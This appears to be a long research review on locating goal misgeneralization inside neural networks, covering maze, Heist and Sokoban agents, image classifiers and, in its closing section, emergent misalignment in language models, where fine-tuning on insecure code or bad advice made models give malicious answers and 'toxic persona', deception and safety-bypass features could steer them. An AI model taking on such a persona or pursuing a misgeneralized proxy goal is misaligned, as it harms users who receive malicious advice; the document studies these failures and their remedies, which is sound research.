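The commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simpler operations but still saw a practical difference between editing an agent's beliefs and editing its values. If an agent is intelligent enough to make complicated plans, editing its beliefs is an unreliable way to control it, because it is hard to predict what it will do with a given false belief. Editing its values, if they could be found, might be more dependable. The team agreed that editing beliefs would not scale, but said they were more interested in how training forms motivations than in this kind of control.

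The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how we describe the failure. If channel 55 encodes a belief, a mouse that walks past the cheese has correct information about the cheese but doesn't act on it, which is close to the textbook case of goal misgeneralization. If the channel is already part of a motivation, the mouse's drive towards the cheese is at least partly active during the failure, but something else outweighs it.

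The cheese vector behaves more like a belief about the cheese than a disposition to approach it, because subtracting the vector resembles hiding the cheese and adding it doesn't make the mouse pursue the cheese more. But the two are hard to tell apart in this network. It only ever used the cheese's position to go there, so either one would produce the same behaviour in almost every test. An agent trained to pursue different targets at different times would be more informative, since it would sometimes have to register an object without approaching it.

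### Why the failure probably arises after the halfway point

Two results suggest that the later layers give less weight to cheese in some places than in others, even when the signal is strong. The edits to the cheese-tracking channels used the same strength at every position, yet they influenced the mouse much less away from the path to the corner. If the mouse had missed distant cheese because these channels failed to mark it, a strong mark should have been enough to attract the mouse. Strengthening the natural signal by adding the cheese vector didn't help either.

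The structure of the network supports this for cheese that is far from the decision square. A convolutional layer passes information only a short distance across the grid. According to the team's forum post, by the halfway layer, cheese in the top-left corner of the image can have affected only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, and cheese in the middle about 100. This is a reach of roughly eight maze squares in each direction, so an activation midway between the mouse and the cheese can depend on both only when they are within about sixteen squares of each other. If they are farther apart, no activation in this layer can combine information about the two, so the network can't yet have compared going to the cheese with going to the corner in that case.

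However, some failures happen at much shorter range. In one of the team's example mazes, the mouse ignored cheese two squares from its starting point, although in another it made a four-square detour for cheese nearer to the top right. The limited reach of the early layers doesn't show where the failure in the first maze began.

Seven more convolutional layers follow the halfway layer, the last of which contains the direction channels, and then come the fully connected layers. The network could lose the influence of the cheese at any of these stages. It may also process the cheese signal correctly, while a stronger signal in favour of the corner travels along a parallel path and meets it only later. The other 117 channels in the halfway layer carry information about the walls and the mouse, and the top-right vector shows that changes in this layer can increase the pull of the corner. Betley's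 observation that channel 121 so often points to the corner in unfamiliar mazes is compatible with both possibilities. If the location signal does survive, though, channel 121's unreliability isn't due to a lack of correct information about the cheese in earlier layers.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the channels keep marking the cheese when the mouse ignores it. Mini and colleagues picked the channels by eye, so they were less likely to pick one that tracked the cheese well near the corner but badly elsewhere. They show many example images but don't report how often a channel's peak coincides with the cheese, how this accuracy varies with the cheese's position, or whether it is lower in the runs that fail.

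Researchers have made such measurements for other agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activations, to recover the goal's position in grids of different sizes. The probes labelled 83 to 99 per cent of goal squares as the goal, but they also gave that label to neighbouring squares, and their accuracy in naming the exact square fell steadily as the grids grew. A signal in the maze network could become less precise in the same way without anyone noticing it in a few images.

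Probing the maze network itself gives the argument some support. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later forum post on the same network, placed the mouse and the cheese in every possible combination of positions in a maze without walls, and trained probes to tell from the activations whether cheese was present. The probes were perfectly accurate in most layers, yet the cheese changed the mouse's preferred moves only when the mouse was fairly close to it. So the activations contained information about the cheese even where it had almost no effect on behaviour. The post also compared activations with and without cheese as the mouse moved away from it. The first layer in which the difference clearly depended on distance was in the last third of the network, after the cheese-tracking channels, which again points to the later layers.

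These probes tested whether cheese was present, not where it was, and a maze without walls has no decision squares. Probes also have a more general limitation, which *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) demonstrates in a different maze task. A probe for the distance to the goal scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it received the goal's raw coordinates, a random transformation of them or a learned representation. The goal's position determines the distance, so a sufficiently powerful probe can compute the distance from anything that preserves the position. Similarly, the cheese's yellow pixels are in the input image of the mouse's network, so a probe could detect cheese even if the network had done nothing to represent it. A successful probe shows that the information is still present, but not that later layers use it.

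The swaps and edits are better evidence that later layers use the signal, but they don't show how strong it is in the mazes where the mouse fails. Researchers could record the position and height of the peak in each of the eleven channels across thousands of unfamiliar mazes, then compare failures with successes in which the cheese was equally far from the corner. If the peaks were just as accurate and just as high in the failures, that would strongly suggest a later or parallel cause. If they were lower, part of the failure would begin before the network's halfway point. Researchers could then raise the peaks at the cheese's real position to the level found in successes and count how many failures this fixed.

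## Retrained agents and other games: does the pattern repeat?

The evidence about channels so far comes from one maze network, trained once. If researchers retrained it with a different random seed, channel 121 would almost certainly not indicate "up" again. The filters in a layer start with random weights and have no fixed order, so a filter that does the same job could end up with any channel number. The retrained network could still have a few channels that each indicate a direction, correctly in familiar mazes and often wrongly in unfamiliar ones.

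The behaviour repeats. Langosco and colleagues report that each kind of goal misgeneralization they demonstrated was consistent across several seeds, and in all thirteen networks with larger cheese regions, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese far from the corner. But networks that behave alike can work differently inside, so we have to look at retrained agents and other games for indirect evidence about the channels.

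### A thousand agents that differ only in their seed

The largest retraining experiment concerns a choice between two objects. In a variant of the maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 mazes where the red line did not block the way to it. It seemed to have learned to go to yellow things rather than lines.

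Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this task. They shrank the mazes to 5 by 5 squares, removed dead ends and drew the objects in pure colours, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. Runs within each experiment differed only in the seed, which determined both the training mazes and the initial weights. The researchers measured an agent's preference by how often it reached one object before the other in 1,000 test mazes. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated 80 per cent as a full preference.

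Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and were just as competent. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. One possible interpretation is that some seeds produce agents that go by shape and others produce agents that go by colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a simpler explanation for much of the difference. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects therefore appear in these grids:

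| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

In training, an agent can find the yellow line with either grid. An agent that relies on the green grid can't detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect both objects and may choose the line, which would look like a preference for shape.

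To test this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had each choose between a red and a green line, which should reveal the grid it relies on. They then used this preference to predict each agent's choice between the gem and the red line. The prediction accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), less than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem. Reliance on the green grid can't explain the second preference, because the gem is visible in both grids, so this agent may have learned something about shape.

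Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. Someone who trained only ten agents would probably not see either outcome.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's result shows that when two features predict the reward equally well, the seed can determine which one the agent uses. They warn that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour may no longer hold after retraining with a different seed. Their result doesn't show that a preference can be located in a few internal channels, because they inferred which colour grid an agent relied on from its choices, without examining its activations. These grids are also called channels, but they are part of the input, whereas Betley's direction channels are the outputs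 of learned filters.

The same could apply to the mouse. In training, "the cheese is up" and "the corner is up" were usually both true or both false, so a direction channel could come to track either. Training with another random seed might produce channels that follow the cheese more closely, or spread the corner preference over many more channels.

### A feature can lack a channel in one layer and have eleven in another

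Even within one network, how easy a feature is to find depends on the layer. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined early layers of one of the maze networks by eye. In the first layer, channels responded to walls, paths and corners. In a somewhat later layer, several channels responded specifically to the mouse, but none responded specifically to the cheese.

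They suggest that the network may ignore the cheese because the cheese's position varied little in training, or that the layer's resolution is too low. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the n = 5 network, which has channels halfway through that track the cheese. Those channels get all their input through the earlier layers, so the earlier layers must carry information about the cheese, even if no single channel there is devoted to it.

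Trim and Grayston also give examples of the pull towards the corner. In a maze without cheese, the network gave "up" a probability of more than 80 per cent. In another maze, where the mouse could go up or move closer to its goal by stepping left, the network gave "left" a probability of 96 per cent. This suggests that the network doesn't simply favour going up, but one maze of each kind can't show how general that is.

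### Shared channels in a game with several targets

The maze agent has only one object to find. In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent has up to four. It collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on Heist and looked for channels that track these targets the way the maze agent's channels track the cheese, possibly with a separate set for each target.

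They had the agent walk through a T-shaped maze and, at every step, recorded the activations with each of the four objects in turn at the end of the path. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. During the walk, a channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way for every object, with an average correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in a later one.

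These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the four images at each step were identical except for one small object. Any channel that responded mainly to the walls or the agent would produce nearly the same curve for each object. The consistent distance between the curves for different objects is better evidence.

Based on that distance, the researchers tried a crude way to redirect the agent. They built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one object in each arm. The agent went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. When they added 4.8 to every activation in a later layer, it went to the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52 per cent of trials.

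Their explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit, and that these activations rise towards zero as the agent collects the objects there. Raising all of the layer's activations makes them resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the green key is next. They are less sure why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key.

The habit of taking the blue key first resembles the mouse's preference for the corner. Training required this order, and the agent mostly kept to it when it was no longer useful. But the researchers changed the habit by shifting a whole layer rather than specific channels, so the experiment is not evidence that the habit depends on only a few channels.

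Another experiment came closer to identifying specific channels, though the set made up two-fifths of a layer. When the researchers set the activations for one region of the maze to zero, the agent avoided that region, whichever object was there, even though nothing blocked its way. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to cause this every time, and leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

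The network might still have a separate signal for each target, mixed with others inside the channels. To look for such signals, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features behaved like the original channels, and a single feature could redirect the agent to several objects depending on how strongly the researchers activated it. This makes hidden target-specific features less likely but doesn't rule them out, because most successful redirections required activations well outside the normal range.

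Only the later layers lack target-specific channels. In the first layer, five channels could each identify the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy, another five the red key and three the gem. The network starts with separate detectors and combines their signals soon afterwards. An investigator who looked only at the first layer would get the impression that the network represents its targets in separate channels.

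Most of these results come from a single saved copy of one small network. The general pattern of negative activations also appeared in copies from other stages of training, but the details of individual channels changed. An explanation that names particular channels may therefore not hold even for other copies from the same training run.

### Sokoban: channels with assigned directions

The Sokoban agent's path channels, which mark where it and the boxes will move, are the clearest case of channels with fixed meanings. Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network fills these channels in:

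1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels on the squares next to them.
2. Other filters extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Those that continue straight on have larger weights than those that turn, so a path normally turns only when it can't go straight.
3. Walls produce negative activations. The same filters pass these back along the path, which weakens a route that leads to a dead end and lets another one grow.
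4. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. A few further channels then pick out the next move and pass it to the final layers.

The researchers could make the agent take a different move of their choice 99.7 per cent of the time by editing the channels in the last step. Like the maze agent's direction channels, these channels are just before the final layers. They control the move almost completely, but the network forms its plan elsewhere. So even perfect control over the mouse through channels 121 and 73 would not show that the corner preference begins in those channels.

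Four more Sokoban networks, trained with other seeds, developed much the same arrangement as the first. Taufeeque and colleagues searched each one for channels that predicted future moves very accurately and found between 28 and 36, including both short-term and long-term ones. All four networks had the filters that extend paths, and most showed the mutual suppression between directions. The automatic search is imperfect. When the researchers checked how well it found box and agent channels, it scored 73.7 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed channels and false finds. Still, a network that stored its plans in some other form would have yielded few such channels. The five networks share a design and a task, so we can't infer that the maze agent's direction channels would also recur after retraining.

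The researchers also tested the agent on puzzles larger than the 10 by 10 grids it was trained on. The network's final layers accept only that size, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that read the next move from the network's memory. The agent solved a zigzag puzzle on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones. In large puzzles, the activations in the path channels faded as the path grew longer, so the agent never completed its plan. Multiplying the weights of the filters that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and another puzzle at 40 by 40. A factor of 1.4 could be too high, and in one 40 by 40 puzzle it caused the plan to get stuck in a loop.

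Here researchers traced a failure in unfamiliar conditions to a cause inside the network and repaired it. The failure was a loss of skill, not goal misgeneralization, because the agent still tried to put the boxes on the targets. The repair also involved more than a few channels. Scaling all the filters that maintain the memory worked better than scaling only those of the path channels, even though the fading was visible in the path channels.

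The Sokoban agent also has a wrong but harmless preference. It loses 0.1 points per step, so it should prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it takes the route whose two ends join up first, which is normally the shortest, rather than comparing lengths. They then set the network's memory so that a route of 13 squares and one of 7 squares each needed only two more squares to be complete. The network chose the longer route because that route's activations were stronger when it reached the target. This proxy for a short route depends on how the network builds paths, and the researchers did not trace it to any one channel.

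### Varied training and interpretable features

The researchers who had earlier found a coin detector in an ordinary CoinRun agent proposed a "diversity hypothesis" to explain why some networks have channels or features that people can interpret. According to this hypothesis, a network will generally develop such features at a particular level of abstraction when its training data vary enough at that level, and not otherwise. In CoinRun, the layout of objects changes from one game level to the next, and the interpretable features detected objects.

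The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and had two people judge whether the features made sense. On average, the judges found 20 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent in those trained on 100,000. The agents' success on new levels also rose, from about 63 to 99 per cent. The ratings were subjective and ranged from 4 to 53 per cent for agents trained on 100 levels. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

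The researchers also tested whether the agent used a feature they had identified. They edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards. Buzzsaws then ended 12.76 per cent of 10,000 levels, compared with 0.37 per cent before, and other failures did not increase. The feature was therefore important and fairly separate from the agent's other skills. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible in the game instead, the original agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them. The edit must therefore have left the network with other ways to detect buzzsaws.

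The n = 5 maze network was trained on varied wall layouts but a narrow range of cheese positions. Under the diversity hypothesis, it should have clear features for corridors and directions but no clear distinction between the cheese and the corner. The direction channels fit this description, since channel 121 clearly goes with "up" but it is hard to tell whether it refers to the cheese or the corner. This agreement comes after the fact, so it is weak support. A better test would be to train a network with cheese anywhere in the maze and check whether its direction channels follow the cheese alone. If the hypothesis is right, narrow training data cause goal misgeneralization and also make it harder to diagnose from the network's features.

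### Changing the training data

Changing the training levels can prevent goal misgeneralization without any knowledge of the channels. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was in a random place. Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it in the test levels, and larger shares helped more.

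Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a very small share may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one in a thousand training mazes and scores range from 0 to 1. An agent that always goes to the corner then has an average score within 0.001 of the best possible. Ordinary training maximises the average score imperfectly, so it may well produce such an agent.

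Their remedy is to train for low *regret*, which is measured separately for each maze:

regret = best achievable score − the agent's score

An adversary chooses the training mazes where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to pursue it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average score is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available mazes. The proof assumes that the adversary always finds the highest regret, that mazes with the cheese away from the corner are available in training, and that the reward is correct in them.

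The researchers tested the idea in three simple grid games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner of the maze. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, and the agent may learn to seek the dish. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests and may learn to collect more keys than it can use. They varied the share of levels in which the two goals diverge from 0.001 to 10 per cent.

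With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless at least about 10 per cent of levels were revealing. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal at 1 per cent, and some did at lower percentages.

The most successful method also made small edits to high-regret levels to create similar ones. Given the exact best score for each level, it was robust in all three games at every non-zero share the researchers tried. But they could calculate that score only because the games are simple enough for an algorithm to solve. With an estimate based on the agent's own best past result, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the key game. Revealing levels in that game contain few chests, so the agent rarely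 achieved a high score by chance, and the estimate was too low.

When there were no revealing levels, the methods could succeed only if their edits could create some. For the mouse, those edits had to move the cheese, because varying the walls would not have been enough.

The corner game also shows that an agent can misgeneralize even when the cheese is easy to detect. The network receives the cheese's position in a separate input grid, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise cheese, but it still learned to go to the corner when there were too few revealing levels. In the dish game, the researchers gave the dish six input grids and the cheese only one, to encourage agents to rely on the dish. As with the red and green grids, the form of the input can affect which goal an agent learns.

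The success of these methods isn't evidence against localisation. The training data help explain why a network came to prefer the corner, while its channels would explain how the trained network turns that preference into moves. New data can change weights throughout the network, so retraining could remove the preference whether it depended on three channels or hundreds. Finding three responsible channels in the n = 5 network also wouldn't change the fact that its training mazes did little to teach it to prefer the cheese to the corner.

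Researchers could connect the two kinds of explanation by continuing to train the n = 5 network on mazes with cheese anywhere, but allowing only the filters of the ten direction channels to change. They would compare the result with applying the same training to ten other channels in that layer and to the whole network. If changing the direction channels worked nearly as well as changing everything, and much better than changing the other ten, then changing a small part of the network would be enough to repair it. The preference might still originate in an earlier layer.

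### Which goal the mouse learned first

Betley's "wild guess" was that the mouse learned to go to the corner before it learned to go to the cheese, and never fully lost the first goal. This is plausible, because going to the corner is a simple rule that brings the mouse close to the cheese in every training maze. Once the mouse always reached the cheese, it could increase its reward only slightly, by taking shorter routes, so there was little pressure to remove what remained of the corner goal. But an agent could also end up with both goals by learning them at the same time.

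The Sokoban work includes a study of saved copies that could serve as a model. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to know when the suppression between competing directions developed. In each copy, they measured the average weight connecting a direction's channels to themselves ("self") and to the channels for other directions ("cross"), and calculated

(self − cross) ÷ (|self| + |cross|)

The result is +1 if each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others, and −1 if it does the opposite. It changed from −1 to +1 by about 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. After that, the weights grew but the pattern stayed the same. If the maze agent develops as abruptly, researchers would need many copies saved early in its training.

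For the mouse, they would retrain the n = 5 network with several seeds and test each saved copy on the same unfamiliar decision-square mazes. They would record how often the mouse chose the cheese and how often the corner, and how reliably the direction channels pointed to each. Because channels can drift, they would have to identify the direction channels again in each copy. If Betley is right, the mouse should nearly always choose the corner in early copies and choose the cheese increasingly often in later ones, levelling off at about the time it begins to succeed in every training maze. Betley's guess is wrong if the mouse is drawn to the cheese as early as to the corner, or if the pull of the corner grows late in training.

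To test whether the corner goal survived only because training ended too soon, researchers could keep training the mouse on the same mazes, with the cheese still inside the 5 × 5 region. If the mouse gradually stopped going to the corner in unfamiliar mazes, longer training would have been enough to remove the goal. If it kept going there after hundreds of millions of additional steps, the goal must have persisted because of the training mazes.

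## Image classifiers and language models: failures traced to a few units

The evidence from game agents comes from a handful of networks. Researchers have studied failures in new conditions much more widely in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and more recently in language models. These failures look different from those of game agents, but they can also come from something the network learned in training, and researchers have tried to find out how small a part of the network is responsible.

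### A clear meaning is a poor guide to importance

Betley looked for channels whose activity had a simple meaning. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* tested whether such channels matter more than others in image classifiers. The researchers gave each channel a score based on μ₁, its average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ₂, its average activation for all other categories:

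selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₂)

A channel that responds to only one category scores 1, and a channel that responds equally to all of them scores 0. The researchers then ablated the channels one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed.

In an 11-layer convolutional network that classifies small photographs, more selective channels tended to be less important (the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428). Most of this relationship came from the early layers, and in the later layers the two were unrelated. In a 50-layer network trained on larger photographs, ablating highly selective channels did no more harm than ablating others.

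Channel 121's clear association with "up" was therefore no reason to expect it to be important. The evidence for its importance comes from the ablation. The comparison is loose, however, because the researchers measured selectivity for image categories, not for features such as the direction of a path.

They also trained 200 networks on the same photographs, varying the initial weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new photographs withstood the ablation of channels better than the five that did worst. Ablation also did more harm to networks that had to memorise random labels than to networks trained on true ones. Given these results, we might expect the mouse's skill to be spread over many channels, because it navigates new mazes well. But the new photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, and the researchers left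 other kinds of generalization to future work, so their results don't show whether a preference that appears only in unfamiliar mazes is equally spread out.

### Good features with the wrong weights

The mouse's cheese-tracking channels seem to mark the cheese even when the mouse ignores it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports something similar in image classifiers. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that combine a bird with a separate background. In the usual training set, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land in all but 240 of 4,795 images, so a network can do well by using the background.

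The researchers varied how often the background matched the bird in training. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each network found hardest:

| Training images with a matching background | Accuracy on the hardest combination | Accuracy with a plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network was trained without any birds on the "wrong" background and did very badly on such images. When the background was removed, it recognised birds about as well as the other networks, so it must have learned what the birds look like. All three networks had first been trained on a large collection of other photographs, which may have helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other tasks without this earlier training.

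Their remedy is to keep the whole network except its last layer and train a new last layer on a small set of images in which every combination of label and misleading cue is equally common. This raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. In a hair-colour task where the misleading cue was gender, accuracy on the hardest combination rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. But average accuracy on the bird task, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, since the background is a useful clue in most images.

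Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a complete image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This resembles Betley's hypothesis of competing pushes, with the bird in place of the cheese and the background in place of the corner. Nobody has directly checked whether the pushes add up this way for the mouse.

A new last layer can't help if the earlier layers failed to learn the right feature. In another task, each image had a simple handwritten digit in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half, and only the bottom half determined the correct label. When the digit predicted the label in every training image, the networks misclassified every test image in the worst group, where the two halves disagreed. A new last layer could still achieve high accuracy if the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing,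 but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

Replacing the last layer only partly reverses some preferences. Standard photograph classifiers tend to go by an object's texture rather than its shape. When the two conflicted, one such network went by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. A new last layer raised this to 34 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 11 percentage points. Training a whole network on images without normal textures raised the share to 81.4 per cent.

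Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to realistic medical data. They conclude that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to misleading cues. Higher accuracy on that group therefore does not prove that the network has stopped using the cue.

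One could try the same remedy on the mouse by freezing its convolutional layers and retraining only the fully connected layers on mazes with cheese anywhere. If the mouse then went to the cheese in new mazes, the last convolutional layer would have to contain enough information to choose the right branch. Channel 121 might still be misleading, but the original network would have given too little weight to better signals. If retraining failed, the useful information would probably be missing from that layer or be in a form that the fully connected layers can't use. Neither result would trace the failure to a few channels, because the retrained layers receive all of them.

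### The best layer to retrain depends on what changed

The last layer isn't always the right place to intervene. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained existing image classifiers further (*fine-tuning*) on a small number of images from the new conditions. They changed one block of layers at a time and froze the others.

When the images had changed, for example by added noise, retraining the first block worked best. When the categories contained different kinds of object, such as different vegetables, retraining a middle block worked best. When a misleading cue had stopped predicting the label, as in the bird task, retraining the last layer worked best. In every case, retraining the best single block worked better than retraining the whole network.

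Two natural changes of conditions gave results that fit this pattern. The table shows accuracy in the new conditions, in per cent:

| Part retrained | Medical images from different hospitals | Satellite images from different places and times |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| whole network | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| earliest layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| last three layers | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

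Lee and colleagues suggest that hospitals differ mainly in lighting, which affects the whole image, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers are better suited to handle.

Retraining only part of a network helps partly because changing every layer to fit a few new images can destroy useful things the network learned before. In a test with noisy images, the advantage of retraining only the first block shrank as the number of new images grew. The most extreme case was a network that adjusted itself continually to corrupted photographs without labels. Its accuracy fell from 46.5 to 1.8 per cent when every layer could change, but rose to 49 per cent when only the first block could. Retraining one block can therefore succeed as much because it preserves the other layers as because the fault lies in that block.

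In unfamiliar mazes, the cheese and walls look the same to the mouse as in training, but the corner no longer predicts where the cheese is. This is most like the case of a misleading cue, so we might expect retraining to work best in the last layers. The experiments on the mouse's halfway layer also suggest that the cheese loses its influence in the later layers. But as Hase and colleagues found for facts in language models, the best place to change a behaviour needn't be where it comes from. A block is also much larger than a few channels, so even a clear result would support only coarse localisation.

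### How a direction differs from a channel

Studies of language models make more precise claims, but usually about directions rather than channels. For each word or part of a word, a language model keeps a list of numbers that its layers successively update. In the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the list has 5,120 numbers. A direction v gives a weight to every number in the list, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If a is the list of activations, the amount of activity along v is a · v, which is the sum of each activation times its weight. Removing the direction gives

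new activations = a − (a · v)v

Removing a direction sets a single unit to zero if the direction's weight is 1 on that unit and 0 on all others. Usually many weights are nonzero, so removing the direction slightly changes thousands of units. A failure can therefore depend on a single direction without being confined to a few units.

Removing a direction can also separate signals that share channels. In the earlier example, where one channel held x + y and another x − y, removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 eliminates the corner signal y and leaves the cheese signal x in both channels. Silencing one channel would leave x and y mixed in the other.

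Finding the right direction is difficult because a layer has infinitely many directions, whereas its number of channels is fixed. Researchers therefore need a method for proposing candidates. One such method, also used on the Heist agent, is the sparse autoencoder, which gives each of its features a direction.

### Personas and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, a team including Jan Betley found that narrow fine-tuning can make a language model misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect, called *emergent misalignment*, largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

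Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, as well as on insecure code, and then searched for responsible features in four steps:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations of the middle layer into 2.1 million features.
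2. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features with large increases.
3. They added each of these features to the activations of the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour without making more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.
4. They subtracted the ten features from the fine-tuned models, which reduced misbehaviour.

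The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. A toxic or sarcastic character is likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, which then also misbehaves on other subjects.

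The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned models examined. It also gave an early warning, because its activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, a level at which the 44 questions revealed no misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were bad.

The ten features are a tiny fraction of the 2.1 million, but they don't all do the same thing. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. The researchers steered with one feature at a time, which shows that each can influence the behaviour but not how much of it the ten account for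 together.

Other models show the same pattern. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding it to an aligned model caused misbehaviour, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four openly available models before and after fine-tuning. Features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules became stronger, while features related to safety and to being an assistant became weaker. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused as many as 62 per cent of its answers to be misaligned, and steering misaligned models brought them back almost to normal.

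Retraining can also remove most of the broad misbehaviour quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on correct code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent, but the model retrained on it was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on correct code. Retraining on a different subject can therefore remove most of the broad misbehaviour while leaving more of the original behaviour in place.

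### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Researchers can remove the suspected directions while they fine-tune a model, rather than repairing it afterwards. This method is called concept ablation fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

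Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, keeping four directions for each. The sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would. The overlap existed before any harmful fine-tuning, so the model already had a shared way of representing reckless speakers.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples normally made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, none of the answers were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, caused up to 45.4 per cent of its answers to be misaligned.

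The intervention also prevented the narrow behaviour that the examples were meant to teach, so the model may have avoided broad misbehaviour only because it didn't learn from the bad advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the broad failure can be separated from the narrow lesson. It also tested only one model. In that model, insecure code caused no more misbehaviour than the same code presented as teaching material, so a central feature of the original finding was missing.

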